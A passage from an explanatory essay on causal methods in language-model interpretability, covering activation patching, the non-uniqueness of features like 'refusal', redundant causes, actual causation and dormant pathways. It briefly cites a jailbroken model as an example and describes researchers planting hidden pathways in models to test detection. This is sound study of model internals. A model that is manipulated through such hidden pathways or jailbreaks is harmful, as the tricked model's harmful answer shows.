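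Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of limit to two iron filings, one of them magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. What an analyst can identify depends on the available interactions.

Even the same prompt can produce different outputs when run twice on a shared server. Mahale cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab that requested 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero, where the sampler always picks the most probable token. It produced 80 different completions, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. They differed because results depended slightly on how many other requests the server was processing. With software that removes this dependence, all 1,000 completions were identical. Without such software, an analyst has to measure how much repeated runs differ and should not report effects smaller than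 that.

### Effects that nobody has run

Full access to the network doesn't help if an analyst relies on an existing set of single-component patches, which may not be enough to identify every effect. Anyone with the weights can patch two heads together, but without that run, a conclusion about their joint effect depends on an assumption about how the heads interact.

Similarly, a result found on some prompts may not hold on new ones. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the choice of dataset as part of the definition of a behavior, because an explanation that works on one dataset often fails on another. In Joshi and colleagues' example, a user has tricked a model into answering a harmful request, and an analyst finds an activation change that would have made it refuse. That result is exact for that prompt, but it doesn't guarantee that the same change would make the model refuse when a user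 tries a different trick.

If the tested prompts are a random sample from a defined population, ordinary statistical methods can estimate the average effect for that population. For other prompts, the analyst has to assume the mechanism works the same way. They can check this for any one prompt by running the network on it, but not for every prompt users might write.

### Is there such a thing as "the refusal feature"?

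The code determines which numbers make up an attention head's output, but not which ones make up "refusal". Researchers usually find such variables by training a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to translate activations into more readable coordinates. Joshi and colleagues argue that a good fit to the activations doesn't guarantee that these coordinates are unique.

Their argument is short. Let r be an encoder that turns an activation x into coordinates, and q a decoder that turns them back. Training makes the reconstruction q(r(x)) close to x. Now choose any reversible transformation t, put its inverse after the encoder, and put t itself before the decoder:

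q(t(t⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x))

The reconstruction is the same for every activation, but the coordinates are now t⁻¹(r(x)). If one version has separate coordinates for speech and music, another has coordinates that each mix the two, and we can't use the reconstruction error to determine which is right.

The choice of coordinates affects causal claims. Suppose a model's refusal score is Y = 3R + 2P, where R stands for refusal and P for politeness, and both are 1 on some prompt. An analyst who uses the coordinates R and P sets R to 0, keeps P at 1, and sees Y fall from 5 to 2. Another analyst uses R and D = R − P, which contain the same information. Setting R to 0 while keeping D at 0 also forces P to 0, so Y falls from 5 to 0.

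| Coordinates | Held fixed | Drop in Y when R becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| R and P | P | 3 |
| R and R − P | R − P | 5 |

Both analysts ran the model correctly and read the same value of R, but they measured different effects because they meant different things by "everything else."

Sparse autoencoders also penalize solutions in which many coordinates are active at once. This weakens the argument, because most transformations of a sparse set of coordinates make it less sparse, so the transformed set no longer scores exactly the same. Joshi and colleagues reply that several sparse solutions can still score about equally well. Sparsity may therefore help find useful coordinates without guaranteeing that they match the concepts a researcher has in mind.

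Successful steering also doesn't identify the model's refusal variable. If adding a vector to the activations makes a model refuse more often, that shows only that the vector can control refusal. In the example, raising R alone increases the score, but so does raising R and P together. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the vector works on other kinds of prompts and affects little else before calling it the refusal variable.

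Better data can help, as in a method from Joshi and colleagues that trains on pairs of examples in which different concepts change. Under its assumptions, the method recovers the concepts up to their order and scale, but it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in the data. Joshi and colleagues also note that some uses don't need a unique answer. Steering may need only the right group of coordinates, while editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual coordinate.

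Joshi and colleagues accept that, for exploration, a feature is good enough if it works on the task at hand. But they point out that success on one task doesn't show when the feature will stop working. There may also be no single correct set of concepts. In that case, the effect of "refusal" is well defined only after the researcher specifies the coordinates and what stays fixed when one of them changes.

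### What each effect requires

| Estimand | Access needed | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Pure or total effect for one prompt pair | read and set activations | repeated runs agree |
| Path-specific effect for one prompt pair | also send different values to different receivers, or chain several runs | repeated runs agree |
| Average of these effects over many prompts | same, plus a sample of prompts | the sample represents the population |
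| Average effect through sampled tokens | token probabilities and control of earlier tokens | independent draws for each token |
| What one sampled reply would have said | complete record, saved draws and sampler code | a chosen coupling; without one, only a range |
| Total effect of a prompt, through an interface | send prompts and read replies | the model and server stay the same |
| Effect through an internal component, through an interface | not identifiable from inputs and outputs | a model of the internals |
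| Joint effect, from single-component patches | existing results only | no hidden interactions |
| Effect on untested prompts | results on other prompts | the mechanism works the same way there |
| Effect of a concept such as refusal | activations, plus data in which concepts vary separately | the conditions that make the coordinates unique |

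## From a measured effect to the claim that a component causes a behavior

Researchers often summarize a patching result with a sentence like "head 9.6 causes GPT-2 small to answer 'Mary'". That sentence can mean several things, and a measured effect that supports one meaning may be irrelevant to the others.

### Five claims in one sentence

Consider a network with a primary head P, a backup head B and an input A:

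P = A
B = A(1 − P)
Y = P + B

On the clean input, A and P are 1, the backup stays at 0 and Y is 1. On the corrupted input, all four are 0.

| Claim about P | Quantity that would support it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The behavior would fail without it | total indirect effect, later components recomputing | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Restoring it is enough | pure indirect effect | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| It carries the information | effect of the input on the component itself, P(a) − P(a') | 1 − 0 = 1 |
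| It writes the answer directly | direct effect, later components frozen at clean values | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| It was an actual cause on this prompt | whether the answer changes when some other components keep their clean values | yes, with B held at 0 |

Deleting P changes nothing, even though P supplies the whole output of the intact network. The third row needs the most care, because a component's activation can differ between two prompts without any later component using the difference. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher must also find an indirect effect on the output, using prompts that differ only in that information.

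Head 9.6, for example, writes toward the right name and has a large pure indirect effect, but its total indirect effect is negative, so the claim that the behavior would fail without it is false.

Each claim also depends on how the researcher defines the behavior. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) studies Gemma-4-26B, a model that can match items by the objects in them or by the relation between the objects. Setting the three heads that most supported relational answers to zero reduced the accuracy of the model's direct answers to chance. The model needed those heads to answer immediately but not to solve the problem, since it got 100% without them when it could reason in writing first.

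A component can also be necessary because the model needs it for almost everything. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the heads that a gradient method ranked highest for each of five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B. On four tasks, this did about as much damage as removing the heads chosen by the strongest methods. But on three of the five, removing the gradient method's heads did more damage on average to other tasks than to the target task. Showing that heads are responsible for one behavior in particular therefore requires comparing the effects of removing them on that behavior and on others.

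### Causes that single ablations miss

Most of these tests rely on counterfactual dependence, the idea that C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers inherited two old problems with this idea. It can miss redundant causes, and dependence does not always carry through a causal chain, since E may depend on D, and D on C, without E depending on C.

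Redundancy takes two forms. In *overdetermination*, several causes act at once, and each would have been enough to produce the effect alone. Suppose the input to a sigmoid function starts at −4 and two neurons each add 8 to it.

| Active neurons | Input to the sigmoid | Output |
|---|---|---|
| both | 12 | 1.000 |
| one | 4 | 0.982 |
| neither | −4 | 0.018 |

Removing either neuron alone lowers the output by 0.018, and removing both lowers it by 0.982. A search that discards every component with an effect below 0.05 would discard both neurons. Mueller answers the objection that redundancy is a problem only for all-or-nothing causes by noting that, although effects in networks are continuous, researchers usually apply a threshold to decide which components belong in a circuit.

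In *preemption*, one cause acts and thereby stops another from acting, as P does to B. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation would find the primary cause and miss the backup, but this is true only if the backup is incomplete. Here B fully compensates for the loss of P, so ablating P alone has no effect either.

Mueller recommends testing both directions: removing a component where it is active and adding it where it is not. In the sigmoid example, denoising detects both neurons, since restoring either one raises the output from 0.018 to 0.982. Denoising also detects P, but neither direction detects B, which is 0 on both prompts. B affects the output only once P is removed, so an experimenter has to intervene on the two together.

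Searching over joint interventions quickly takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and far more groups of three or more. Mueller suggests adding components greedily, one at a time. Vaidyanathan and colleagues start with large random sets and gradually shrink them, from 142 heads to 7 in Llama-3.1-8B, while learning which heads make a set's effect large. They estimate that this improves on training with single heads in all three of their models, but the evidence is weak because each of the nine estimated improvements was smaller than one standard deviation of its uncertainty.

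It is also unclear how often overdetermination occurs. Backup heads are well-documented cases of preemption, but Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component still has a measurable effect. Nam, Conklin and Yang (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, later reported that Llama 3 models contain several small sub-circuits that are each sufficient for a task. This is closer to simultaneous overdetermination, unless the sub-circuits share heads that the task requires.

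Even rare omissions could bias the field's conclusions. Mueller points out that models may store some kinds of features more redundantly than others, and ablating one component at a time would systematically miss those kinds.

### Why causal links do not always chain together

Mueller illustrates the second problem with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but the boulder didn't cause the survival. In equations, with 1 for yes:

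duck = boulder
survive = 1 − boulder · (1 − duck)

The boulder falls, and the hiker ducks and survives. If the boulder fell and the hiker didn't duck, the hiker would die, so survival depends on ducking. If the boulder never fell, the hiker wouldn't duck but would still survive, so survival does not depend on the boulder.

Head A may have no effect on the output even if A strongly affects head B and B strongly affects the output. Mueller cites two conditions that together guarantee that A does affect the output in such a case. A must be able to produce every value that B can take, and every path from A to the output must go through B. Individual heads and neurons rarely meet either condition.

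Mueller suggests that chains would hold if B were the entire residual stream, since all information passes through it. But this satisfies only the second condition, because a single head might move the stream only in directions that don't affect the output.

If researchers include only components with a measurable effect on the output when they draw a circuit, they can lose the explanation of how the model builds an intermediate result. For example, one published circuit for how the small model Pythia-70M continues a numbered list with "4" includes a feature for succession, the step from one item to the next, but nothing that feeds into that feature.

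Mueller repeated the search with the succession feature's activation as the outcome. The search found first-layer features for specific numbers, then features for lists of numbers and for increasing sequences, which led to the succession feature. It also found features for numbered citations, which may reflect the test prompts more than the mechanism. Mueller recommends keeping some of these local links and reading each edge only as a claim about the two components it joins.

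### Actual causes

Philosophers and computer scientists use the term *actual causation* for what caused a particular event, such as whether this match caused this fire, rather than whether matches cause fires in general. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, note that even complete knowledge of a system's causal network doesn't automatically answer such questions, and they give artificial neural networks as one example.

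Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential definition in 2001. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it to three conditions. X is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables (possibly empty) such that, if they keep the values they actually had, changing X prevents the outcome.
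3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, so the simple test doesn't count her throw as a cause. Halpern's definition lets us hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we then remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause. The case of P and B has the same structure, with P in Suzy's role and B in Billy's.

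Halpern's example of overdetermination is a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started alone. Changing only one of them never prevents the fire, whatever else is held fixed, so the two together are the cause, and each is only part of it. The two neurons in the sigmoid example are also parts of a cause in this sense if the outcome is an output above 0.5.

Holding other variables at their actual values is the same operation as freezing later components. We freeze all of them to measure a direct effect and none to measure a total effect, while Halpern's second condition lets us freeze any subset. An S-inhibition head can therefore be an actual cause through the name movers even if its own direct effect is negligible. The definition gives a yes-or-no answer, so the outcome has to be an event, such as "Mary" having a higher logit than "John". *Computing Actual Causes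 for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts this definition because it avoids known problems with preemption and is less complex to compute than earlier versions.

The definition can still lead to strange conclusions. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without it.

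The earlier toy model of erasure has the same structure. Its output is x + f, where x is 1 and f = −x is a later component that cancels it. If we remove x but hold f at −1, the output falls from 0 to −1, so x counts as a cause of the output not being negative. If we remove x and let f recompute, the output stays at 0.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that structural equations alone are not enough, and added a theory of what normally happens. The 2015 paper uses the same idea for the bodyguard story, because a world with poison and no antidote is abnormal there. For a network, this raises the question of which internal states count as normal.

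### States that no input produces

Part of the objection to cross-world counterfactuals still applies when an experimenter can run any intervention on the network. The experimenter can compute Y(a, M(a')) exactly, without assuming cross-world independence, but the run combines an activation from input a' with the rest of the network running on input a. The network may never enter that state without intervention.

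Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised an early version of this concern in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They studied *subspace patching*, which replaces an activation only along a chosen direction. Their simplest network has three hidden units, which take the values (x, 0, x) when the input is x. Its output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output equals x.

The input affects the output only through the third unit. The first unit also varies with the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 on every real input. Suppose an experimenter patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the correct output for an input of 5, but the patch produces it by changing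 the second unit, which the network never uses on real inputs.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In the indirect-object task, the S-inhibition heads send later heads information about whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired output. They applied it to the MLP in layer 8, which seemed to contribute little to the task, and to the residual stream after that layer.

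| Patched at the last token | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that reaches the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the right answer, while patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Dropping the part of the direction that cannot reach the output eliminated most of that effect. The researchers concluded that the patch had activated a dormant pathway.

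In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They thought the search had failed, not misleadingly succeeded, because the direction it found flipped only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a consistent shift of about half the logit difference matters even if it rarely flips the answer on its own, because several components usually contribute to the answer.

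Wu and colleagues also tested the diagnosis on the three-unit network. When they restricted a patch along the third unit to the part that reaches the output, the result fell from 5 to 1.8, so the unit that really carries the signal would count as an illusion. However, their calculation also shortens the direction. If we rescale the remaining part to the direction's original length, the result is 5 for both the third unit and the illusory direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is higher than the third unit's 1.8. The diagnosis therefore fails to separate the two in this network with either calculation, and this failure supports the critics' doubts about the test more than their own example does.

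In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) later looked beyond subspace patching and showed how easily a patch leaves the range of natural activations. Suppose a class's activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its center. They found that three common methods, including DAS and reconstruction by sparse autoencoders, produced activations outside the natural distribution.

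Such a departure is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it, but it can be misleading if it activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues built a small network, took two inputs of class B, and added the average difference between classes A and B to each. The network classified both as A, as intended, but the output alone would not reveal that it did so through different units. For one input, it used a unit that also responds to real examples of A. For the other, the whole score came from a unit that no real example of A activates.

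Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect this in language models. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which successful interventions had relied on them.

Distance from natural activations did not reliably identify interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. In a task about gendered pronouns, wrong-mechanism successes scored as more unusual than genuine ones on two common distance measures in only 21–46% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter a decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often requires a larger change.

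Their own test limits each later neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. It ranked the two kinds of success correctly in 82–100% of comparisons when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the test ranked them correctly in just 39–70% of comparisons in the three larger models.

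In the unmodified models, whole-activation patches showed no reliance on out-of-range neurons, and other standard interventions relied on them in at most 0.8% of successes. The exception was a form of DAS that could not use the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement depended on out-of-range activity.

These results are reassuring about ordinary patching, but the check behind them can miss a lot. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of the cases with out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of those with unusual combinations. It also covered only MLP neurons at the final position, so it could miss pathways through attention.

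An unnatural state can still be informative. Ablation, for example, can reveal backup heads, whose role is a real property of the weights but doesn't show up in ordinary runs. Wu and colleagues regard a confirmed dormant pathway as interesting evidence about a network's latent causal structure. Grant and colleagues and Liu and Chen both conclude that the harm from an unnatural state depends on the claim being made. A patch that works reliably is enough to show that a direction can control an answer, but the claim that the model normally uses that direction also requires evidence that the same later components produce the answer in ordinary runs.

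### Variables are the analyst's choice

A different objection is that causal analysis begins only after someone has chosen the variables, and the analysis cannot validate that choice. Halpern's examples show how much its conclusions depend on the variables chosen. In one, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin and the train arrives either way.

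If one variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch isn't a cause of its arrival, but the flip does count as a cause if separate variables record whether the train took the left track and whether it took the right. We can then hold "took the left track" at its actual value of "no" and undo the flip, so the train takes neither track and never arrives.

The softmax example from the discussion of self-repair has the same ambiguity. When two positions carry the same value, removing one appears harmless if we recompute the attention weights, but harmful if we hold the other position's weight fixed. Holding it fixed, however, leaves weights that don't sum to 1, which a softmax never produces.

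In the three-unit network, even the difference between a genuine and an illusory direction depends on the coordinates. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction play the role of the unit that carries the signal. They argue that real models are less flexible, because a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. The architecture is therefore a reason to prefer some choices of variables over others, though it doesn't single out one.

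Researchers can also judge a choice of mediators by its purpose. Mueller and colleagues propose that a good set of mediators should be small, work on a wide range of data, explain little besides the behavior in question and stay faithful to the model. These standards conflict, since treating the whole network as one mediator would explain all of its behavior without helping anyone understand it. Their importance also depends on the goal. An engineer who wants to edit a model may not care whether people can understand the components.

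The objection is strongest for labels such as "name mover" or "truthfulness feature". Rerunning the code can confirm the effect of changing an activation, but not that the label describes what the activation represents. To check the label, people have to examine many examples, including ones where it should not apply. If a study publishes its labeling procedure and examples, others can check the labels as well as the measured effects.

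### What a study should report

A reader can work out which effect a study measured if the study states four things:

- *What stayed fixed.* This includes the prompt and any later heads, MLPs, attention patterns or normalization denominators that the researcher froze. For a gradient method, the study should list every stop-gradient and its purpose. Mueller also asks researchers to say exactly what they treat as a mediator.
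- *The reference values.* The study should say where replacement and frozen values came from: a matched prompt, an average, zero or a random draw. Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting how far the patched states depart from natural ones, and repeating the intervention in different contexts.
- *The metric.* A logit difference needs both answers named, and a percentage needs its denominator.
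- *The averaging.* The result depends on which prompts and token positions the study included, and on whether it averaged the effects before or after dividing. The study should also report the spread.

For head 9.6, the word "causes" can be replaced with measured effects that a reader can check. Over 1,000 indirect-object prompt pairs, researchers replaced the head's output on the clean prompt with its output on a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names, and let all later components recompute. This raised the logit difference between the correct and the repeated name by 0.473 on average. Putting the head's clean output into the corrupted run raised it by 1.085.
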